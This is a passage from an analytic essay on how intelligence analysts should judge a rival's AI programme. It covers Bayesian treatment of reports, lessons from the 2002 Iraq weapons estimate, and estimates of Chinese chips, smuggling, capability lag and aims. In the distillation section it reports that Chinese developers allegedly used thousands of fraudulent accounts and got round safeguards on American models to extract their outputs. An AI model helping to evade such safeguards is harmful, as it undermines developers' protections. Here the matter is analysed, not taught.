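- the **indicators**, meaning observable signs, named in advance, that would raise or lower its likelihood.

The author of a piece of speculation cannot do this.

Indicators are the hardest part of an assessment to fake. Someone who speculates that China's army runs a secret AI project well ahead of any public model tends to count opposite observations as support. If leading scientists stop publishing, the speculator says they have joined the project, and if they keep publishing, the speculator says that is cover. A claim that fits every possible observation gets no support from any of them. Barnett and Scher suggested watching for experts who drop out of public view. This could be a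 useful indicator, but only for an analyst who knows how often experts do so for ordinary reasons, such as taking a job at a company that publishes nothing.

An assessment can pass the test and still be wrong or rely on poor sources. The test is useful because it lets readers see which parts of the assessment to challenge.

### Counting a report twice

Suppose analysts think there is a 10 per cent chance that the secret project exists, which makes it "very unlikely". A source then reports that it exists. The analysts judge that they would be four times as likely to receive such a report if the project existed as if it did not, for example 40 per cent against 10 per cent.

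Imagine 1,000 cases like this one. The project exists in 100 of them, and the report turns up in 40 of those. It doesn't exist in the other 900, and the report turns up in 90 of those anyway. That makes 130 reports, of which 40 are true, or about 31 per cent. The same sum in odds is quicker:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1/9 × 4 = 4/9, and 4/(4 + 9) ≈ 31%

The report has tripled the probability, and the project is still "unlikely".

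A week later an allied government passes on a report that also describes the project. If the analysts treat it as independent and equally strong, they multiply the odds by four again, to 16 to 9. The probability is then 64 per cent, and the project is now "likely". But if the ally had been talking to the same man, he would have told the ally the same story whether or not the project existed. In that case the ally's report adds no evidence, and the estimate should stay at 31 per cent, which is "unlikely".

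In practice, reports often overlap only partly. If the ally's source had seen a little for himself, so that the new report was one and a half times as likely if the project existed than if it did not, the probability would rise to 40 per cent, which is still "unlikely".

The starting probability, or prior, matters just as much. The first report raises a prior of 5 per cent to 17 per cent, and a prior of 20 per cent to 50 per cent. So three analysts who agree completely about the source can honestly write "very unlikely", "unlikely" and "roughly even chance". The prior therefore belongs among the stated assumptions.

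Analysts seldom have data for numbers like these, and the arithmetic can make a guess look scientific. It is useful mainly because analysts have to consider how often a report like this would turn up if there were nothing to find, a question people tend to skip.

### Room for imagination

The official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 blamed them partly on a failure of imagination. Someone should have thought hard about hijackers using airliners as weapons, even with very little evidence that any planned to. A rule against speculation might seem to risk the same failure. ODNI itself tells analysts to "imagine possible futures to mitigate surprise and risk".

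Analysts can imagine a danger, though, without claiming that it is likely. For officials who demand a bottom line with no argument, Davis recommended what he called an "If, Then Projection": the analyst names what is driving the situation, states the premises and explains what follows if they hold. A scenario can take the same form. One about rented chips might read:

> This is a scenario, not a forecast. If a Chinese developer rented 50,000 leading chips at one foreign site through shell companies and kept them for three months, it could train a frontier model before any government noticed. We have no information that anyone is doing this. We would start estimating how likely it is if several new companies with no other business leased adjoining capacity, or if a data centre used far more power than its known customers needed.

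The passage gives no probability because its author has no basis for one. Some readers will find that evasive, since a minister has to treat the danger as having some probability. If the evidence supports an upper limit, the analyst should give it. But an analyst who writes "5 per cent" because it sounds suitably small has invented information, and people will keep using the number after they have forgotten where it came from. Without a number, the scenario can still help collectors decide where to look and help analysts suggest cheap precautions. The minister should decide whether to act on a danger of unknown probability.

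The label matters because details make a story seem more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though an invasion followed by a suspension cannot be more likely than a suspension for any reason. Details about shell companies and power bills could likewise make a scenario about a rival's AI programme seem more likely to a minister.

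### Iraq's weapons, October 2002

American intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons on 1 October 2002, after about three weeks' work. It stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. The United States and its allies invaded the following March. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed most of its chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

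The agencies had information about Iraq's weapons, but most of the direct evidence was old because United Nations inspectors had left in December 1998. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and against its own Kurdish population in the 1980s. It had hidden a nuclear programme that inspectors uncovered after the 1991 war, and it had admitted to a biological weapons programme only in 1995. It had never accounted for all its old stocks. More recently, it had tried to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, and satellites had photographed tanker trucks at ammunition depots.

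Analysts could conclude from this that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" only by assuming that Iraq was still doing what it had done before, and that it hid things because it had things to hide. Both assumptions were reasonable, but the agencies did not present them as assumptions, and the conclusion reads as a report of fact. Elsewhere the estimate listed Iraq's possession of these weapons among the points on which the agencies had "high confidence", so a reader could not tell how probable they thought it was or how good the evidence was.

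The Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed the estimate in 2004 and concluded that most of its main judgements either overstated the underlying reporting or were not supported by it. The committee also described a practice it called layering, in which analysts built new judgements on earlier ones without carrying over the uncertainties. A presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reached a similar verdict in 2005. In the *Analysis* chapter of its report, the commission listed among its most troubling findings that analysts "have a difficult time stating their assumptions up front". It added that inquiries going back decades had found many of the same weaknesses.

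The evidence on biological weapons shows how a single source can look like many. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came almost entirely from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had invented it. German intelligence passed on about a hundred of his reports but would not let American officers question him. Some of the apparent support for his story came from another defector, whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had already identified as a fabricator. The agencies still relied on that defector's reports because nobody had withdrawn them.

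Analysts misjudged how often they would see the tanker trucks if Iraq had no chemical weapons. They thought the trucks were there to decontaminate spills of chemical agent, and they saw more trucks in 2002 than before. But the United States had been photographing the depots more often, which would have produced more sightings in any case. The trucks also had innocent uses, such as fighting fires.

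The estimate meets the working test best in its treatment of alternatives, but only for nuclear weapons. The State Department's intelligence bureau found no compelling case in the evidence for a renewed nuclear programme, and the Energy Department's experts correctly thought that the tubes were probably for rockets. Nobody set out an alternative for the chemical and biological weapons, such as the possibility that Saddam Hussein had got rid of them but wanted Iran to think he hadn't.

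The worst failure was in how analysts used indicators. Many took a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons well, so finding nothing could not count against the judgement. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles by the time of the invasion, but the agencies did not revise the estimate. Their judgement had begun with real information, but it had become as hard to refute as speculation.

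Better methods might not have produced the right answer. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the evidence available in 2002 made it more probable than not that Iraq had weapons programmes, and that careful analysts would have reached the same conclusion with less certainty. That seems right, given Iraq's record. But a minister who reads that Iraq probably has these programmes, though recent evidence is thin and much of it comes from one man the analysts have not met, learns something quite different from a minister who reads that "Baghdad has" them.

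### What China took from American models

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*, notes that the report looks mainly at three American companies that use such models (Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor) and makes 12 recommendations. But one of its five findings is about the source of China's progress: "Much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models".

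The extraction works by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. If the finding is right, American developers might slow China more by guarding access to their models than the US government could by cutting off its chip supply. Directive 203 does not bind Congress, but an analyst using the claim to advise a minister needs to know whether it is an assessment or speculation.

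Much of the public evidence came from American developers. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI told Congress the same month that DeepSeek had used unauthorised distillation, according to Semafor's *US firms accused Chinese rivals of training their AIs using American models* (2026). CyberScoop reported that an unnamed OpenAI executive had earlier told a House committee that an internal review had caught DeepSeek employees getting round the safeguards on OpenAI's models to extract their reasoning. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 more fraudulent accounts.

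In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further in a joint advisory on distillation campaigns, accusing six Chinese developers of taking billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. The House committees drew on this advisory, classified briefings and talks with American AI developers.

These sources are less independent than they look. Caixin's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic championed the federal investigation. A minister who hears the same thing from the developers, the agencies and Congress may therefore be hearing some of the same evidence three times, though the agencies may well have their own intelligence, and the House report has a classified annex. Directive 203 also requires analysts to disclose motives such as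 the developers' commercial rivalry with the Chinese companies.

For the narrow claim that distillation happened, the overlap does little damage. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each reported detecting it on their own services. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, calls the evidence strong. The committees' finding claims a good deal more than that, and its parts are of different kinds:

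| Part of the claim | Kind of statement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious accounts sent American models millions of requests | Information | The developers' own records |
| Named Chinese companies ran the accounts and trained models on the answers | Judgement | Patterns of use that the developers and agencies traced |
| Without those answers, the companies would have made much less progress | Linchpin assumption | Little public evidence; experts disagree |
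| Much of China's progress therefore rests on extraction | Judgement | Only as strong as the linchpin |
| The extraction was theft | Legal and moral judgement | A breach of the developers' terms; the law is unsettled |

The assessment depends on a claim about what would have happened without distillation, which logs of requests cannot establish. The NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of Chinese development. Scale is poor evidence of how much or how little distillation contributed. Billions of tokens are few beside the trillions of words in a full training set, but developers use far less text in the later stages of training, where good answers from a strong model can help a great deal. The agencies also write that distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper. That may well be true, but it does not show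 how far the same companies would have got without it.

An analyst should also ask about a smaller problem with the advisory's dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. R1 first came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period the advisory gives.

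Experts disagree about the linchpin, which is how much distillation helps Chinese developers keep up. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that Chinese developers lock in gains from each generation of American models they distil. Toner told the Senate that public information does not make clear how much distillation has helped, and that it is unlikely to be even the main reason Chinese companies keep up. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), Chan says that the distillation campaigns do not fully explain Chinese progress, and points to published innovations that American researchers recognise. He lists other probable causes, including more efficient models, smuggled chips and computing power abroad. Toner and Chan both testified in April, before Kimi K3 and the September advisory. The agencies have since added much detail about who distilled what, but it bears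 more on whether distillation happened than on how much it mattered.

Some of the popular evidence is weaker than it sounds. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* treats an early DeepSeek model's frequent claims to be ChatGPT as significant evidence of distillation. A distilled model might well make that mistake, but so might a model trained on web text that already contained many of ChatGPT's answers, so the mistake should only slightly change an estimate of whether the model was distilled. Chinese research papers are a more independent source. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use*, they describe using distilled models, or propose using them, for surveillance and for military and cyber operations. However, these papers are evidence of how distilled models are used, and are little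 help to a minister judging how much Moonshot has benefited from Claude.

The Chinese replies vary in value too. China's government rejects the accusation against Moonshot and insists that the country's AI sector has advanced independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). The government would deny the accusation whether or not it were true, so the denial is almost no evidence. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the affair as an extension of an older American story about Chinese theft and predicts that it will lead to controls on models and algorithms. That may be a fair reading of American motives, but it does not bear on whether the accounts existed.

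Moonshot's own reply is more useful because somebody could check it. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. Randy Xia of Moonshot answered that Fable had come out on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, so the company must have set a world record by doing the research, distillation, training and release in 15 days. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn carried his answer in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

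If Xia's dates are right and Moonshot had no earlier access, Fable cannot have been the foundation of K3. But Moonshot could have built most of the model beforehand and used Fable's answers in the last days of training. The agencies allege something close to this, referring to fine-tuning and particular skills such as mathematics and software engineering. Anthropic's dated logs could show which account is closer to the truth. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who rightly complained about missing evidence. Some of them also pointed to technical innovations in K3, but those don't rule out distillation.

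It is unclear whether "theft" is the right word for the distillation. Toner describes it as a breach of the American companies' terms of service, which is a contractual matter, but says it might sometimes count as improperly acquiring trade secrets. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that the American companies lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. In July Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, published a letter that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed, urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised taking of data. Nvidia sells chips to anyone allowed to buy them, so its motives deserve the same scrutiny as Anthropic's.

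The claim also became stronger as it was repeated, much as judgements did in the Iraq estimate. The agencies wrote that companies took the data and that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. In the foreword to the House report, the two chairmen write without qualification that the state itself is using what was taken, saying that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap".

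On the public evidence, an analyst could defend something like this:

> Several leading Chinese developers almost certainly trained models on answers from American models, a practice called distillation. We have high confidence in this judgement because three American companies detected the practice separately. Distillation probably made Chinese development faster and cheaper. We have low confidence in any estimate of how much, because we do not know what the same companies would have achieved without it.

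The statement also needs indicators. If American developers shut out most of the suspicious accounts and Chinese models then fell steadily further behind, the committees' finding would become more likely to be true. It would become less likely if the gap stayed the same, or if Chinese models showed abilities they could not yet have gained from any American model. Comparing two versions of a model, one trained with distilled answers and one without, would provide better evidence than these indicators, and American laboratories could do this with their own models, without Moonshot's cooperation.

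## What can be known about a rival's AI programme

The House committees claim that China is closing the gap. Several organisations have measured that gap, and their 2026 estimates ranged from about two months to about a year. One difficulty is that "how far behind is China?" can refer to a programme's *inputs* (its chips, power, money and staff), its *capabilities* (what its models can do) or its *intentions* (what its leaders want it for). Analysts can count most inputs to within a factor of two or three and can test a published model quite precisely, but they can only infer intentions. Knowing one of these is not enough to work out the others. For example, China has roughly a tenth of the world's AI chips, but its best models are only months behind.

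### Counting chips

Chips sold by listed companies are the easiest input to count. Epoch AI takes the AI revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter, splits it among chip models using the company's remarks to investors, and divides by estimated prices. It then compares the result with Nvidia's own statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025, a better check than most estimates in this field have.

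ChinaTalk used similar figures for the chips China bought legally, so the first range below is narrow. All the numbers are in H100-equivalents.

| Source of China's compute | Central estimate | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' accounts |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Indictments and press reports |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Chinese companies' reports |
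| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Tenders, press reports and an allowance for rentals nobody has found |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

A colleague at ChinaTalk separately estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk says it is confident only that the number is right to within an order of magnitude, which is much wider than the range in the table.

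A reader of the estimate pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) An H100 delivers about one petaflop with 16-bit numbers and about two with 8-bit numbers, so the official total equals about 1.6 million H100s if the speaker meant 16-bit numbers, or 800,000 if the speaker meant 8-bit. ChinaTalk's total without rentals is 1.8 million.

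Much of the apparent disagreement about China's share of the world's compute comes from definitions, though a minister who hears several figures in one week may conclude that the experts are guessing. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's count of chip owners, which leaves out smuggled chips. About 10 per cent of the compute produced since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, according to the customs records summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. ChinaTalk, which also counts rented chips, gets 14 per cent.

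A total in H100-equivalents understates how many users China's chips can serve. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has about 15 per cent of the arithmetic power of its contemporary, the H200, so it adds little to the total. But it has a lot of fast memory, and according to ChinaTalk it is arguably better than an H100 at running trained models.

### Smuggled chips

Smugglers do not publish records of the chips they move, so researchers have to estimate the number from indirect evidence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods. The first adds up public allegations that chips were diverted on their way to a lawful buyer, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of black-market dealers in China by the number of chips each sells.

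The allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If they cover 80 per cent of all diversion, the true total is about 350,000, and if they cover 10 per cent, it is 2.8 million, before any discount for chips that never reached China. Epoch AI's best guess is that 25 per cent of diversion has been detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Using those rates is reasonable, but it means that the most influential number in the estimate rests partly on data about other crimes.

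After its discounts, the diversion method gives 530,000 (with a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million) and the resale method gives 700,000 (230,000 to 2.3 million). Epoch AI combines them into a single estimate of 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million). The combined range is narrower because averaging independent estimates cancels some of the error. It is probably too narrow, since several of the same cases appear in both estimates, making them only partly independent.

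Three research groups' similar estimates of chip smuggling are weaker evidence than they appear to be, because they are not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk took that estimate as its starting point, and Epoch AI modelled its resale method on it. CNAS (2025) had drawn on 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, data it called "patchy and likely unreliable". Where sellers gave their stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for a listing of whole servers and 400 for a listing of separate cards, which implied roughly 100,000 chips in all.

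A single indictment can change such an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's central figure for 2025 was 240,000. It rose to 312,000 after prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware.

Customs records are more valuable because they do not depend on the same journalists and prosecutors. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI finds this gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through Hong Kong, but a gap this large in servers suggests smuggling.

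Inspections can mislead too. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen cited an investigation which found that smugglers who knew an inspector was coming had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines. An inspector who checks serial numbers against a list would report that nothing was missing.

### How errors multiply

Suppose an analyst estimates smuggled compute by multiplying the number of dealers, the chips each sells in a year, and the computing power of an average chip. Each of these figures could be too high or too low by a factor of two. If all three are off by that much in the same direction, the estimate is off by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. With an estimate of 400,000, the true figure could be anywhere from 50,000 to 3.2 million.

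If the errors are independent, some of them will probably cancel. Errors that multiply turn into errors that add once we take logarithms, and independent errors that add combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

combined factor = 2^√(1² + 1² + 1²) = 2^1.73 ≈ 3.3

The range around the estimate of 400,000 is now about 120,000 to 1.3 million. This is a 90 per cent range if each factor of two also marked a 90 per cent range and the errors in the logarithms follow a bell curve.

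Real errors usually fall between these two cases. An analyst who wrongly thinks smuggling is a small trade will tend to underestimate both the number of dealers and how much each one sells.

Adding uncertain estimates produces less proportional error than multiplying them. ChinaTalk's range for China's total compute matches the sum of the four low ends and the sum of the four high ends in the table. The total would reach either extreme only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, a 90 per cent range for the total would be about 2.2 to 4 million. A minister can therefore be surer, in proportion, of China's total compute than of how much of it was smuggled.

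### What China makes for itself

Reports about Chinese chipmakers often give production targets instead of actual output. Chan (2026) told Congress that Huawei was expected to make 750,000 of its newest Ascend chips this year and that its rival Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000. Chinese chip plants also aim to raise their production of advanced wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) fivefold within two years. Some of these targets will not be met on time, but earlier figures for Huawei turned out to be too low. Epoch AI relayed reports that the company had made 200,000 AI chips in 2024 and was aiming for 400,000 in 2025. ChinaTalk later counted 1.25 million over a slightly longer period.

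Even so, analysts can be fairly sure that Huawei will not match Nvidia soon. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, which China struggles to make. Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and will get 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte. That would put Huawei's output at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as China makes for it, its output would still be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Because the conclusion holds even if the estimate of Huawei's memory is far too low, it is more useful to a minister than a precise figure that depends on every input being right.

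Money and staff are harder to compare. According to Chan, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years, while the four largest American cloud and internet companies plan to spend $650 billion this year. Those figures come from companies that answer to shareholders. Beijing has also announced a $138 billion venture fund, but it covers robotics and other industries, and a fund's size is weak evidence of what it has spent. Chan also notes that up to half of the researchers at a leading AI conference in 2022 were Chinese. That figure doesn't show which country employs them, and a count of papers misses anyone whose employer forbids publication.

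### What a satellite can see

Satellite images show when a data centre goes up, how big it is and how much cooling equipment it has. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power the servers can draw. Dividing that by the power each chip needs gives the number of chips.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) applies this method to the Inner Mongolian campus that Cottier and Bye studied. It puts the power available to the servers at 170 megawatts and the computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents. The pictures support the power estimate much better than the computing estimate, because to get from one to the other Epoch AI had to assume that the halls contain two particular Huawei chips. It inferred this from company disclosures and from what Huawei had available. The same building full of Nvidia's latest chips would have considerably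 more computing power and might look identical from above.

Satellite images cannot show whether a data centre's servers are busy, and they are better for following a known site than for finding a new one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* noted that nobody had published a baseline assessment of the method's benefits and limits, and set out to supply one with two case studies, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee. The owners had announced both sites, whereas a government trying to hide a cluster could spread it over several ordinary commercial buildings.

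In its comparison of national computing capacity, the Federal Reserve (2026) sensibly treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems. It also leaves China out of its chart of clusters planned up to 2030, which misleads readers far less than showing a zero would.

### Measuring the capability gap

A *capability lag* is how many months or years a rival's best models are behind the leading ones on a stated test. The most careful public measurement comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, and put the lag at about eight months.

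CAISI ran the model on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the benchmarks before seeing any results. Two of them are not public, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model on the answers. CAISI ran the model on chips it rented, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly.

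To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing that treats models as pupils and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, and CAISI rescales the abilities so that an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, give or take 28, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A lead of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 13, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving. The eight-month figure is based on V4's resemblance to an American model, GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

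V4 looked better on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, where it matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI's individual results suggest this is because some tests are too easy to separate the models. V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent on one set of competition mathematics problems, but on CAISI's private software test V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which writes the chip export rules, and politicians use its work. When CAISI reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's earlier models lagged on performance, cost and security, the commerce secretary cited the report as proof that American AI dominates. But CAISI has also published findings that weaken that claim, including that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper to run than the closest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

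Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index and compares the best model from each country over time. On this index, Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The error in a single score can change a model's estimated lag a lot. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scored 144.6, with an error range of 141.0 to 147.2. OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, scored 141.0, and xAI's Grok 4, from July, scored 147.4, so DeepSeek-V3.2's lag could be anywhere from about five months to about ten.

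Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described how the release upset American policymakers who had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. The newsletter Interconnects also shortened its estimate of the lag. A week later, the British and American government institutes UK AISI and CAISI published much less alarming results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked models to turn 41 known flaws in web browser software into working attacks. K3 never achieved the most serious kind, which lets the attacker run any code on the target's machine, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5. The institutes called the assessment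 preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests they could run.

These estimates of the lag are not all measuring the same thing:

| Who | What they compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Best released American and Chinese models, partly on private tests | About 8 |
| DeepSeek, as CAISI reads its results | V4 and American models, on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 |
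| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| UK AISI, as reported by The Decoder | Open and closed models | 4–7, down from 6–10 in early 2025 |
| Interconnects | One researcher's view after Kimi K3 | 3–5, down from 6–9 |

Some of the rows compare open models with closed ones. This approximates a comparison between China and the United States, because the best open models have lately been Chinese and the best closed ones American. But if an American company published the weights of its best model, the gap between open and closed models would disappear even though China would be as far behind as before.

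The skill a test measures matters more than a model's place on an overall index. Code Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models wrote the better web page, ranked K3 first in the world. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, The Decoder reports that K3 scored about 39 per cent, while some American models came close to 90. Both results are sound, but a minister worried about cyber attacks or weapons research should give the vote on web pages very little weight. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI, also compares the two countries in its chapter on technical performance, which includes a section headed "Model Performance Converges at the Frontier". One would expect results on familiar tests to converge if models are getting equally good, but also if the tests are getting too easy.

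Estimates of China's lag also depend on when they are made, because the lag grows while China waits for its next strong model and drops on the day one comes out. That model may come from a company nobody was watching. Gul (2026) points out in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that China has a changing group of dozens of capable developers. CAISI was testing DeepSeek in April, and by July Moonshot was in front.

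Together, the 2026 measurements support an estimated lag of roughly four to eight months on broad tests, and a longer one on difficult mathematics and cyber attacks. These measurements also become outdated quickly. By December, CAISI's evaluation of V4 was seven months old, and the lag it had measured was only slightly longer than that.

### Models that nobody outside has tested

All of these numbers describe models that their developers chose to release. When K3 placed third on one widely used index, RANE (2026) noted that the ranking did not include Mythos, a model Anthropic had not released to the public. Chinese developers may have unreleased models as well.

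How much this matters depends on how long each side holds its models back. Suppose that the lag between release dates is eight months, that American developers finish a model four months before they release it, and that Chinese developers do so one month before. Then

true lag = release lag + American delay − Chinese delay = 8 + 4 − 1 = 11 months

If the delays were the other way round, the true lag would be five months. A four-month delay is plausible, since OpenAI announced its o3 model, with test scores, in December 2024 and released it the following April. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows their usual delay. Moonshot and DeepSeek compete for attention and probably release quickly, but a laboratory working for China's army would have no reason to release anything.

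Tests of today's models also cannot show how far behind Chinese developers would be without the gains they get from American models and smuggled American chips. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that analysts considering a policy of slowing down should separate these gains from what China can do with its own chips, data and talent. A Chinese developer that is eight months behind because it is following someone might not be able to overtake, while one that is eight months behind using its own resources might continue at the same pace whatever Washington does.

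### What Beijing wants

ODNI publishes an Annual Threat Assessment on behalf of the American intelligence agencies. The March 2026 edition, quoted in Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), calls China "the most capable competitor" to the United States in AI and describes it as "driving AI adoption at scale", at home and abroad. The 2025 edition was more explicit about China's aims, describing a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's "most influential AI power by 2030".

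In testimony to Congress a month later, Chan went further, saying that Chinese policymakers are not trying to build *artificial general intelligence*, meaning AI that matches people at almost any mental task. He cited the national AI plan of 2017 and the recent "AI Plus" initiative, which aim to put AI into manufacturing, health care, science and public services. He added that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for their own purposes.

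These accounts are more compatible than the debate in Washington suggests. A country could become the most influential AI power by spreading cheap, useful models through its factories and around the world, and the agencies themselves emphasised adoption in 2026. Neither account gives much support to the idea that Beijing is racing to build superintelligence, but neither rules it out.

Beijing's published plans are good evidence that it wants AI used widely in industry, because thousands of local officials have to act on them. But a government that was also pursuing general AI in secret would publish the same plans, so they should hardly change an analyst's view of whether a secret effort exists.

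How China uses its scarce chips is more informative. A state racing to build superintelligence would probably concentrate its best chips in a few very large clusters for a favoured laboratory. Horinger has modest capacity and probably many customers, which is some evidence that China isn't racing. But Chan himself attributes the Chinese focus on efficiency and applications partly to a shortage of chips and capital, so that focus may be partly forced on China and could change if the shortage eased.

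Chinese companies' intentions matter as well as Beijing's. A company such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, both of which talk about building general AI, could get a long way towards it without any decision by the government, and the leadership could then take over the result. Governments can change their aims quickly, while chip plants take years to build, so an assessment of Chinese aims goes out of date faster than an assessment of Chinese memory production. An analyst might reasonably write that Beijing's main aim is probably broad economic and military use, but express low confidence in any judgement about what its leaders would do if superintelligence came within reach. A sudden transfer of chips from many companies to one would be a useful indicator that Beijing's aims had changed.

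### The six-million-dollar model

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that worked through problems step by step and came close to OpenAI's best on several tests. A week later investors panicked, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of its market value in a day, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Gul's article puts the loss across American technology shares at $1 trillion. Much of the alarm arose because DeepSeek had apparently trained its model for less than $6 million.

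The number came from a technical report that DeepSeek had published in December 2024, and it was for a different model, V3, on which R1 was built. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

The same report said that this figure covered only the final training run. It excluded salaries and earlier research and experiments. Because it was based on the cost of renting chips, it also excluded the cost of buying them.

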